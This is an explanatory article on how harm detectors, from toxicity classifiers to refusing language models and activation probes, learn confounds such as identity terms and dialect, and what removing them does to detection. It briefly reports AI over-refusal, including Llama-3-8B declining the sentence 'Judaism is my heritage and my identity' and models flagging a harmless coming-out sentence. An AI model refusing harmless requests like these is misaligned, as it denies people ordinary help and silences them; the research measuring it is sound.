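# Removing confounds from harm detectors and what it does to the detection of real harm

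## How harm detectors come to rely on confounds

A harm detector is a system that classifies texts, requests or actions as harmful or harmless. Websites use harm detectors to hide abusive comments, and AI companies use them to stop people from getting a language model's help with, for example, a cyberattack. Most detectors learn from examples. People label texts as harmful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the detector until its output matches the labels. The procedure does not ensure that the detector matches them for the right reasons. If comments about a social group are abusive more often than other comments, the group's name helps predict the label, and the detector can learn to flag comments because they contain the name. A confound is a feature, like the name, that is correlated with the harm label in the data but should not by itself determine it.

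The most familiar kind of harm detector is the toxicity classifier, which scores how abusive a text is. For years the usual choice was Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and researchers and platforms increasingly use general language models with a written instruction instead.

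A language model that refuses some requests is also a harm detector, since it has to decide which ones to answer. Its characteristic false alarm is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, reports that the small open model Llama-3-8B declined to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

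Other detectors are monitors, which check what passes through a model while people use it. Some monitors are themselves language models. Others are probes, small classifiers that developers train on the monitored model's internal vectors, the long lists of numbers that encode its input at each layer. The vector for an input at a given layer is the model's representation of that input. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages over the words of the prompt. If the average passes a threshold, the system steps in. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained more elaborate probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as full language models with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, because the monitored model computes the vectors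 anyway, and the work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. A representation contains a harm signal, the information that predicts real harm, but it also encodes topic, tone and dialect, and a probe's weights can draw on any of them.

Four confounds matter most here: identity terms, dialect, topic and alarming words. An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dialect is more diffuse because it shows in spelling, grammar and vocabulary. Most of the research on it concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that one widely used open classifier gave AAE an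 average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as it gave standard American English. Topic is a confound because a criminal deploying malware and a security analyst taking it apart ask about the same material, so their requests may differ in little except purpose. Alarming words are the profanities, slurs and violent verbs that people associate with harm but that also appear in harmless sentences, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

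### Ten thousand comments

A website might have 10,000 comments, 1,000 of which mention a certain group. If 400 of those 1,000 are abusive, and 450 of the other 9,000 are, then the rate of abuse is 40% among comments that mention the group and 5% among the rest. The crudest detector that could exploit this difference would flag every comment that mentions the group.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
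|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the group (flagged) | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Does not mention it (not flagged) | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 850 | 9,150 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, here 600 of 9,150, or 6.6%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag, here 450 of 850, or 53%. These rates make the detector look only mediocre because they don't show which harmless comments it flags. The rule flags all 600 harmless comments that mention the group and none of the 8,550 that do not.

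Most detectors give each item a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the false positive rate and miss rate it gives. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the rule scores every comment that mentions the group 1 and every other comment 0, its AUROC is 0.70. But its AUROC is exactly 0.5 both among the comments that mention the group and among those that don't, so the 0.70 comes entirely from the confound.

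A respectable AUROC does not guarantee a usable operating point either. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a test of probes on 70 matched pairs, each made up of a harmful and a harmless request that share topic and wording style but differ in what the writer asks or means. The threshold came from a separate set of harmful requests, about 95% of which scored above it. At that threshold, the probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Plain accuracy is even less informative because it does not distinguish false alarms from missed harm. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared small open models on the same balanced items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

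Some real detectors come close to the rule in the example. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested an English word list on hateful statements without slurs or profanity, and on harmless sentences that look like hate. The list missed 61% of the hateful statements and flagged 53% of the harmless sentences. Much of what it caught contained words like "gay" and "black", which also triggered its false alarms. The best learned detector in their test reached an AUROC of 0.87 in English, while individual human annotators scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. However, the detector's developers had built it to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech.

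The newest language models do considerably better with identity terms. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with the names of seven groups in turn. When only the name varied, false alarm rates differed little between groups. But two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, so the group's name still affected their verdicts.

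### Why training rewards the shortcut

The rule in the example makes 1,050 errors (450 misses and 600 false alarms), while a detector that never flags anything makes only 850. Training still gives the mention a weight, because it usually minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. Cross-entropy is the average of a penalty on each comment, which is −ln *p* if the comment is abusive and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, where *p* is the probability of abuse that the detector assigns. A detector with no information beyond the overall rate assigns 8.5% to every comment, and its average penalty is 0.291. One that assigns 40% to comments with the mention and 5% to the rest has an average penalty of 0.246, which is 15% lower.

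The detector then combines that weight with everything else in the comment. Suppose that a curt tone doubles the odds of abuse, whoever the comment is about. For a curt comment that doesn't mention the group, the odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 10%. For an equally curt comment that does mention the group, they rise from 2:3 to 4:3, or about 57%, so a detector with a 50% threshold flags only the second comment.

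Developers often train on data in which abuse is far more common than on the site itself, and on such enriched data the shortcut makes fewer errors than flagging nothing. If they keep all 850 abusive comments from the example and draw only 850 of the harmless ones at random, about 56 of those harmless comments will mention the group. The shortcut then makes about 506 errors, compared with 850 for flagging nothing.

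A model can rely on a confound even when better evidence is available. Dixon and colleagues point out that a model capable of using context still needs enough harmless mentions to learn from; without them it has no error signal that would force it to tell harmful mentions from harmless ones. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that a linear model can use a confound even when legitimate features determine the answer completely. Their smallest case has one training example with a target of 2, where a legitimate feature and a spurious one both have the value 1. The model can fit this example by giving the legitimate feature a weight of 2, or by giving each feature a weight of 1. When several solutions fit the data perfectly, training tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Since 1² + 1² is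 less than 2², the spurious feature gets half of the weight.

The shortcut is unacceptable because of where its errors fall. It removes every harmless comment that mentions the group, including those from members describing their own lives and from people objecting to the abuse, and it misses the 450 abusive comments that don't mention the group. The rule also depends on 40% of mentions being abusive, which may not be true anywhere else. On a forum where members of the group talk mostly to one another, perhaps one mention in a hundred is abusive, and the same rule would be wrong 99 times out of 100. But the 1,000 comments that mention the group contain nearly half of all the abuse, and a detector that ignores the mention has to find that abuse by other means.

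### Where the correlation comes from

How much of the 40% reflects real abuse depends on how the data was collected, and one source of the correlation is sampling. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain between 10 and 300 abusive tweets. Dataset builders therefore search for words and topics that tend to attract abuse. One heavily used collection of 16,165 tweets contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators, and "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in it. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers judged that at most 5% were.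 In the same collection, 99% of the racist tweets came from a single account, so a classifier could do well at finding racism by recognising one person's style.

Annotators' mistakes can also create confounds, because annotators often judge a text without its context. In the Twitter dataset behind *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), annotators saw neither the profile nor the conversation, and they marked as toxic a tweet whose author was only complaining, with a mild swear word, about being annoying. Khani and Liang found the phrase "username is gay" labelled toxic. Annotators can make the same kind of mistake with dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.42 between AAE and the label "offensive" in one dataset. If annotators had mislabelled 100 of the 400 mentions labelled abusive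 in the example, the true share would be 30%, but a detector trained on their labels would learn 40%. Testing would not reveal the error, since the test labels normally come from the same annotators.

Even in a random sample with correct labels, mentions of a group can correlate with abuse, because people who write abuse choose their targets. Pew Research Center's *1 in 4 black Americans have faced online harassment* (2017) reports that a quarter of Black Americans had been targeted online because of their race or ethnicity, compared with 10% of Hispanics and 3% of whites. In ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment Survey 2022* (2022), 72% of marginalized young people reported harassment over some aspect of their identity, compared with 46% of others. These surveys count people rather than comments, so they don't show what share of a group's mentions is abusive. That share could be low even for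 a group that attracts much abuse, if the group also comes up very often in harmless comments.

In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, the strength of the correlation with toxicity varied from word to word. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Feminist" appeared in 0.05% of toxic comments and 0.05% of all comments. We cannot tell from these counts which source produced a correlation. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the make-up of the online population, labellers' biases and the selection of items as possible causes, and measures the skew in a classifier's scores whatever its cause.

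The choice of remedy depends a good deal on where a confound comes from. Better data would correct confounds caused by sampling and annotation errors. Other confounds reflect the uneven distribution of abuse in the world, which an accurate dataset would reproduce.

### Removing a confound

Developers can remove a confound in three ways. They can take it out of the text, as Khani and Liang did when they replaced identity terms with a neutral token. They can change the training objective, for example by training the detector alongside a second model that sees only the confound, so that the detector gains little from also relying on it. They can alter the representation, for example with linear erasure, which applies a linear transformation so that no linear classifier can predict the confound from the result.

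Researchers disagree about whether detectors should rely on confounds. Some argue that a detector should not use the confound at all, because doing so leads it to falsely flag people who have only mentioned a group, spoken a dialect or raised a topic. Others argue that the confound provides real evidence of harm, so a detector without it will miss abuse, often abuse aimed at the same people. A third group would leave the detector's features alone and correct the labels and data, arguing that a detector trained on accurate examples is less likely to rely on the confound.

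## The case for removing the confound

The main argument for removing a confound is that its false positives silence people who wrote nothing abusive. In the example of the 10,000 comments, the crude rule hides 600 harmless comments because other people wrote 400 abusive ones. The more abuse a group attracts, the more strongly its name predicts abuse and the more of its members' own comments the rule hides, which adds to the harm that moderation is meant to prevent.

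Some language models still make this error. Hu gave several of them a sentence describing coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B did not. Newer detectors also partly agree with simple lists of banned words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares one such list with three guardrails, which are detectors that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Agreement beyond chance between the list and each guardrail ranged from 0.25 to 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. Earlier research found that such lists suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators.

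The damage a false positive does depends on how a website uses the score. Dixon and colleagues point out that a site which deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word might appear sooner than others.

For dialect, much of the early evidence comes from Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, then ran the classifiers on tweets by two sets of users. The first set wrote mostly in language typical of Black neighbourhoods, with many features of AAE, and the second mostly in language typical of white neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the first set's tweets offensive,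 compared with 6.5% of the second set's. Another labelled 17.8% of the first set's tweets abusive, compared with 8.0% of the second set's. Of eleven such comparisons, nine showed a higher rate for the first set, one showed no difference, and one showed a higher rate for the second set (for a "racism" label that the classifier hardly ever used).

Some of this gap could reflect vocabulary, so Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank but persisted. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, one classifier labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Among tweets with a reclaimed racial term, two classifiers used the hate label slightly more often for the white-aligned tweets. Nobody had labelled the Black-aligned or white-aligned tweets for abuse, so these figures are flag rates rather than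 false positive rates, and the researchers could not rule out that one set contained more abuse than the other. Dialect can't be removed by deleting a list of words, so other researchers have tried to train it out of the representation with an adversary, a second model that tries to predict the dialect from that representation.

A detector that relies on a group's name also fails when people start using the name differently, or when a company moves the detector to another site. On the forum where one mention in a hundred is abusive, a detector that had learned the 40% rate would overestimate the odds of abuse by a factor of 66, compared with about nine for a detector that ignored the mention and used the overall rate of 8.5%. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found this kind of failure in BERT, a language model that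 researchers then often adapted for classification. They trained it on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and tested it on 12,500 New York Times articles that mention groups. It flagged 22% of the articles, although they contained no hate speech outside quotations.

The early studies found that removing the confound hardly changed detectors' overall performance, which supports the case for removing it. However, the studies differed a good deal in what they removed and how.

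### Balancing the data

Dixon and colleagues left identity terms in the training data and changed how often they accompany abuse. They listed 51 common terms and identified those that were much more frequent in toxic comments than in comments overall. For each of these, they added harmless texts containing the term until the share of texts with the term that were toxic matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of text lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their model was sensitive to length. In the example, this would take about 3,700 more harmless mentions and lower the share of mentions that are abusive from 40% to 8.5%.

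Harmless comments with these terms were scarce, so the researchers took text from Wikipedia articles and assumed that it was harmless. When they checked 1,000 of these texts, 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 texts to about 128,000 comments. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts to make sure that any improvement didn't come simply from more data.

Their test used 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting each term into templates such as "I am a ..." and "I hate all ...". They measured how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate and added up these distances. Balancing reduced the sum by 29%, while the control model's sum rose slightly. The corresponding sum for miss rates fell by 16%, so balancing made both error rates more even across terms. AUROC on ordinary comments went from 0.960 to 0.959, but it could hardly have changed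 much, since even a word like "gay" occurs in only one comment in 200.

Jigsaw then used the method in Perspective. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) compared the first version of its toxicity classifier with the sixth. They paired harmless template sentences containing an identity term with toxic ones without it. For "homosexual", the toxic sentence scored higher in only 43% of pairs with the first version, which is worse than chance, and in 91% with the sixth. For "gay", the figure rose from 57% to 84%. Toxic sentences with these terms still scored above harmless sentences without them almost every time, so this test showed no sign that the sixth version missed more toxic sentences.

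Results on real comments improved less. Borkan and colleagues found most of the gains in comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data, and little change when comments of all lengths were taken together. Results did not improve for groups such as Black and Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. Balancing seems to work roughly where developers apply it, so they have to know in advance which terms are affected.

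### Making scores independent of the group's name

A more direct approach requires a sentence's score to stay the same when it names a different group. Garg, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started from a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" an 85% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 6% (98% and 2% in the version published in 2019). They call the sentence with the swapped name a counterfactual, and they studied several ways to close the gap between the two scores.

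Blindness replaces every identity term with the same token, both in training and in use, so the detector can tell that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Suppose 1,000 of the other 9,000 comments in the example mention a second group, and 50 of those are abusive. A blind detector pools the 2,000 comments that mention either group, 450 of them abusive, and learns a rate of 22.5% for both. That is down from 40% for the first group and up from 5% for the second. A harsher variant, hard ablation, sets the vector of each identity term to zero, so the detector can't even tell that the comment mentions a group.

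In counterfactual augmentation, developers keep the group names in the training data and, for every comment that names a group, add a copy that names another group and has the same label. In the example, each of the two groups then appears in 2,000 comments, of which 450 are abusive, so neither name predicts abuse better than the other. But the trained model can still give a comment and its copy different scores.

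Counterfactual logit pairing adds that pressure to the training objective, which becomes

Σ *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|

Here *J* is the ordinary loss for a comment *x* with label *y*, and *x*′ is a copy of the comment with each identity term replaced by a different one chosen at random. The function *g* gives the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* = *f*(*x*) is the probability of toxicity that the model assigns. λ sets the weight on the difference between the logits for *x* and *x*′. The original scores of 85% and 6% correspond to logits of 1.7 and −2.8, which are 4.5 apart. With λ at 5, this pair adds a penalty of about 22 to the objective, while the ordinary loss for scoring a harmless sentence at 85% is only 1.9. Training therefore pushes strongly to bring the two scores together.

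The following scores from Garg and colleagues show the effect on harmless and toxic sentences, with λ at 5 for logit pairing.

| | Original model | Blindness | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Gay people are bad | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Some people are straight | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Straight people are bad | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
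| Jewish people are bad | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

For "gay", the original model scored the harmless and toxic sentences only 0.07 apart. The difference grew to 0.31 with blindness and 0.52 with logit pairing. This is the strongest case for removal, because the detector gets better at telling abuse of the group from harmless mentions of it. For the sentences about Jewish people, however, the original model already separated the two by 0.68, and both methods narrowed the difference. Removal apparently helps most where the group's name dominated the original score.

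On the whole test set, AUROC stayed between 0.961 and 0.963 for every method, so Garg and colleagues concluded that a classifier doesn't need identity terms to perform well. But with each model's threshold tuned for overall accuracy, the methods generally raised the true negative rate on comments with identity terms and lowered the true positive rate, so the models cleared more of the harmless comments and missed more of the toxic ones. The shift was especially large for terms that the original model associated strongly with toxicity, such as "gay", for which hard ablation gained the most true negatives and lost the most true positives. The researchers think that the original model had used identity terms as evidence and that the other models could not recover all of that evidence from context. They leave it to developers to decide which error matters more. Later work has measured how much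 blindness harms individual groups.

The protection also depends on the list of terms. The researchers trained with 35 identity terms and held back 15. On short real comments, swapping one trained term for another changed the original model's score by 0.133 on average. Blindness reduced this to zero by construction, and logit pairing reduced it to 0.001. For the held-back terms, the change was 0.124 with the original model, 0.123 with blindness and 0.111 with logit pairing. A comment can also refer to a group without using any listed word, for instance by mentioning same-sex marriage. Linear erasure, a later method, has a guarantee that does not depend on a list of words.

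### Letting the context decide

A detector that is blind to a name can't use it even when the surrounding words make it relevant. Kennedy and colleagues wanted to limit only what the name contributes by itself. They estimate this contribution by sampling and occlusion, which replaces the words near the name with others sampled from a language model, then measures how much the hate score drops when the name is masked. The average drop over many such replacements is the name's importance, φ. It is large if "Muslim" raises the score whatever surrounds it, and small if the word raises the score only next to an insult, because most of the replacements contain no insult.

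The training objective then becomes the ordinary loss plus α Σ φ(*w*)². The sum runs over the group names *w* in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term pushes each name's own importance towards zero, whether it is positive or negative, but the model can still learn combinations of names and other words.

Kennedy and colleagues compared the penalty with deleting 25 group names from the text. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran most of the experiments. Each cell in the table gives the original study's figure first, then the rerun's. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful).

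| Trained on Gab | Harmless articles flagged | Hateful posts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22% / 30% | 33% / 42% | 68 / 60 |
| Names deleted | 10% / 16% | 40% / 44% | 63 / 58 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 17% / 25% | 31% / 34% | 70 / 64 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 10% / not run | 31% / not run | 67 / not run |

In the original study, deleting the names more than halved the false positives on newspaper articles but raised the miss rate on Gab by 7 percentage points. The stronger penalty reduced false positives just as much without raising the miss rate, but it lowered precision on Gab from 70% to 64%. After training with the penalty, insults and words such as "poisoned" and "infection" gained importance, which suggests the model learned more from the context.

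The rerun partly supports the original findings. Purohit and colleagues got lower scores with every method on Gab, and they say they could not confirm that the penalty catches more hate than deletion does. But in their results the penalty missed 34% of hateful posts and deletion missed 44%, about the same advantage as in the original study. The rerun gave less support for the benefit on newspaper articles. With training data from Gab, the weaker penalty lowered the share of articles flagged by only 4 points, and deletion lowered it much more. With training data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the original study had reported a fall from 7.7% to 4.6% with the stronger penalty, while the rerun found a slight rise, from 8.1% to 9.1%. Results varied by several points between runs, so neither study establishes how large the benefit is.

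### Debiasing word vectors

Developers can also try to remove information about group identity from word vectors. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, tested two older methods on embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. Hard debiasing finds the directions in which the vectors for words like "he" and "she" differ most, deletes the component along those directions from neutral words such as "doctor", and moves the identity words so that neutral words are equally far from each of them. Soft debiasing shrinks the component instead of deleting it. They applied both methods to three sets of embeddings and trained detectors on the results, keeping the vectors fixed so that training could not restore what the methods had removed.

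They used one collection of tweets with information about who wrote them to see whose harmless posts the detectors flagged, and another with information about the targets to see which groups the detectors missed abuse against. The effects differed between groups and embeddings, and most were too small to distinguish from chance. F1 changed by less than 3 points in every case. One of the clearer effects was harmful and involved the detector that used vectors trained on Google News. It had at first missed hate against women less often than hate against men, but both methods made it miss significantly more hate against women, and that advantage disappeared.

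Across the experiments, Sun and colleagues found that embeddings with weaker associations between neutral words and particular groups tended to have fewer false positives and more misses. They attribute this to the loss of contextual information. Fixed word vectors are dated, and the result may not carry over to models whose vectors depend on the whole sentence. Still, Garg and colleagues had found a trade-off in the same direction seven years earlier with different methods.

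### When a swap changes the meaning

All the methods that equalise scores across groups assume that a sentence means much the same thing whichever group it names. Garg and colleagues concede that this is sometimes false. In their example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but people rarely say "That's so straight". A detector that has to score the two equally will either miss the insult or flag a sentence that insults nobody. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and accept that a detector may score the two sentences differently. They leave open how to decide which pairs should get the same score, since some groups are more vulnerable to attack than others.

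One variant of logit pairing applies the penalty only to comments labeled non-toxic, because a harmless sentence about one group usually stays harmless when it names another, whereas abuse often relies on a stereotype about its target. But this variant may still give similar scores to a pair of comments when changing the group changes whether the comment is toxic. Logit pairing teaches the model nearly identical vectors for all identity terms, and the model uses the same vectors when it processes toxic comments.

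Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, choose the pairs more carefully. If a post tells Mexicans to go back to their countries, replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" preserves the attack, but replacing it with "women" produces a sentence that hardly makes sense. The researchers use the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely each version is, and pair a post only with versions at least as likely as the original. Posts that fit one group much better than any other therefore get few pairs or none. To check that such posts are specific to a group, three of the researchers tried to identify the group from four options in 500 posts with its name hidden. They picked the right group 75% of the time.

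The selective method neutralises a group's name where another name would fit equally well, but lets the detector use the name where the attack depends on who the target is. On Gab, it matched the F1 of an unmodified BERT, at 73.3, while hiding the names gave 71.2 and pairing only non-toxic comments gave 70.0. On Stormfront, it scored 82.0, compared with 78.5 for the unmodified model and 70.9 with hidden names. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues ran these four models on harmless newspaper sentences, the selective method also had the most even false positive rates across groups.

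## The case that the confound carries evidence of harm

A hate speech detector needs information about the target of a comment. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a pair of examples: "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not. If developers remove the confound by deleting group names from every comment, the detector loses that information. Mathematical results from Khani and Liang also support keeping the confound. They show that removing it can cause errors even when it adds no information, and can make a detector rely more on other confounds.

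### Necessary but not sufficient

Definitions of hate speech generally require a target. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) lets developers adapt its definition to their task, but the text must always refer to a target group. One of its examples, "They should lock you up!", is threatening but becomes hate speech only if the writer adds a slur for a group. *xList-Hate* (2026), a method that splits the judgement into yes-or-no questions, requires both a protected target and hostility towards that target, so a mention alone is not enough.

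Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express this distinction with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it with another word that fits the context would change the text's label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to a text without that label would give the text the label. In film reviews, both probabilities are low for the title "Titanic", so a detector of positive reviews should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary, because removing it reverses the meaning, but it is rarely sufficient. Joshi and colleagues call any feature with low sufficiency spurious, which includes "not" even though readers often need it to understand a review.

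A group's name is more like "not" than like "Titanic" because it can affect whether a sentence is hateful. Replacing "women" with "oranges" changes the label of "I hate women", although adding "women" to a harmless sentence rarely makes it hateful. Replacing "women" with another group's name, however, leaves the sentence hateful. The argument therefore counts most against methods that delete the name or set its vector to zero. It counts less against blindness, which hides only which group a comment mentions, although the group's identity does matter in asymmetric cases such as "That's so gay".

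The argument also depends on what the harm label means. "You make me sick" is abusive whoever it addresses, so a detector of general abuse doesn't need a group's name to flag it. Balkır and colleagues tested whether hate detectors depend on group names more than abuse detectors do. Using three datasets, they trained three BERT detectors on hate labels and three on broader abuse labels. They then took hateful sentences about women and Muslims that a detector had flagged, and used a language model trained on harmless posts to rewrite parts of them. The name's necessity is roughly the share of rewrites without the name that the detector no longer flagged. Its sufficiency is roughly the share that the detector still flagged when the name stayed and other words changed.

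In five of six comparisons, the name was more necessary for the detector trained on hate labels than for its counterpart trained on abuse labels. The table shows three of the detectors. Where there are two figures, the first is for women and the second is for Muslims.

| Training data | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged | Hostility to objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, hate labels | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 2% / 78% | 5% |
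| Twitter, abuse labels | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.82 | 2% / 78% | 37% |
| Another dataset, hate labels | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 36% / 82% | 0% |

The Twitter detector with abuse labels depended least on the group's name, and it flagged 37% of sentences like "I really can't stand cauliflower". The detector in the last row depended on the name most and made no such errors, but it flagged most harmless mentions of Muslims because the name was also nearly sufficient to trigger it. High sufficiency silences people who merely mention a group. Deleting the name removes that sufficiency, but it also removes the need for a group to be named before a sentence is flagged.

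Some current language models make the errors one would expect when a detector does not recognise the target. Two models in Wang and Song's tests missed more hate against women, and Hy4 Preview had the larger gap. It missed hateful statements about women in 30 sentence templates. In 22 of these, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, although it had cited protected status when at least one other group's name replaced women in the same sentence. Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech to the instructions, which covers sex but doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4's excess miss rate for women hardly changed, but for immigrants it rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. It then missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition didn't list immigrants. A model's explanation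 may not describe how it reached its verdict, but the hateful statements were the same with and without the definition.

The same tests show how much the definition of harm matters. All four models made the same mistake on 26 items, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage". The benchmark labels these 24 as not hateful, but a website that wants to remove all abuse would want them flagged. The argument from necessity is therefore strong for hate speech but much weaker for general toxicity, the label that Dixon and colleagues and Garg and colleagues used.

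The confound can also carry evidence of harm in balanced data, because a necessary feature need not correlate with the label. Joshi and colleagues show this with sequences of ten numbers, where the label is 1 if either the first two numbers match or the number 2 appears somewhere, but not both. In balanced data, the presence of a 2 doesn't help predict the label by itself, yet removing it always reverses the label. Models trained on such data still clearly encoded whether a 2 was present. Similarly, balancing can stop a detector from using a group's name as a shortcut while still letting it use the name in combination with other words. When Joshi and colleagues instead projected a necessary feature out of a language model's representation, accuracy fell sharply, whereas projecting out irrelevant punctuation did little damage.

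Balancing the training data does not make a detector equally good on all kinds of input. Joshi and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where shared words are a common confound. They trained a model only on pairs with many shared words, balanced so that the overlap didn't predict the answer. The model did poorly on pairs with few shared words, which require other knowledge. By the same reasoning, a detector trained on balanced data could still miss more abuse of one group than of another if attacks on the two groups take different forms.

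### Errors without any loss of information

Removing a group's name from comments can make a detector worse even when the name is irrelevant to the label and the rest of the comment already contains any information the name could provide. Khani and Liang prove this for linear models with more features than training examples, where it happens because training tends to choose small weights.

They use the one-example training set that showed why a confound receives half of the weight, but there is also a second legitimate feature. The target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and the confound is *s* = *z*₁ + *az*₂, where *a* is some fixed number. In the training example, *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is 0, so *s* is 1 and *y* is 2. A model without the confound gives *z*₁ a weight of 2 and *z*₂ a weight of 0, since nothing in the data calls for more. A model with the confound gives *z*₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each.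 Its prediction is

*z*₁ + *s* = *z*₁ + (*z*₁ + *az*₂) = 2*z*₁ + *az*₂

so it has in effect given the unseen feature a weight of *a*. The correct weight is 2. Removal therefore increases the error whenever *a* is closer to 2 than 0 is, which means whenever it lies between 0 and 4.

Suppose that, in a harm detector, *z*₁ counts insults and *z*₂ counts coded phrases that were absent from the training data. If *a* is 1, comments with coded phrases tend to name the group. A comment with one coded phrase and no insult should score 2. The model with the confound scores it 1, because the name raises the score, and the model without the confound scores it 0. If *a* is −1, the confound increases the error, and the model with it scores the comment −1.

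Adding a third feature shows why removing the confound helps some groups and hurts others. Let the target be 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃ and the confound *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃, with the second and third features both 0 in the only training example. With the confound, the model has effective weights of 2, 2 and −2, which match the target on the second feature but are off by 4 on the third. Without it, the weights are 2, 0 and 0, which are off by 2 on each of those features. If the second and third features are uncorrelated and average zero in a group's comments, removal raises the mean squared error for that group when the variance of the second feature is more than three times that of the third.

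Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 gives the general condition. If *w* is the weight that training gives the confound, then using the confound changes the mean squared error on a group by

*w*²*B* − 2*wC*

*B* and *C* concern only the directions of variation that the training data did not cover. *B* measures how much the confound varies along these directions in the group's comments, and *C* measures how much it varies with the target along them. The confound helps when this expression is negative, which means that the confound's relationship with the target has the same sign in the unseen directions as in the training data, and *w* is less than twice the best weight for the group.

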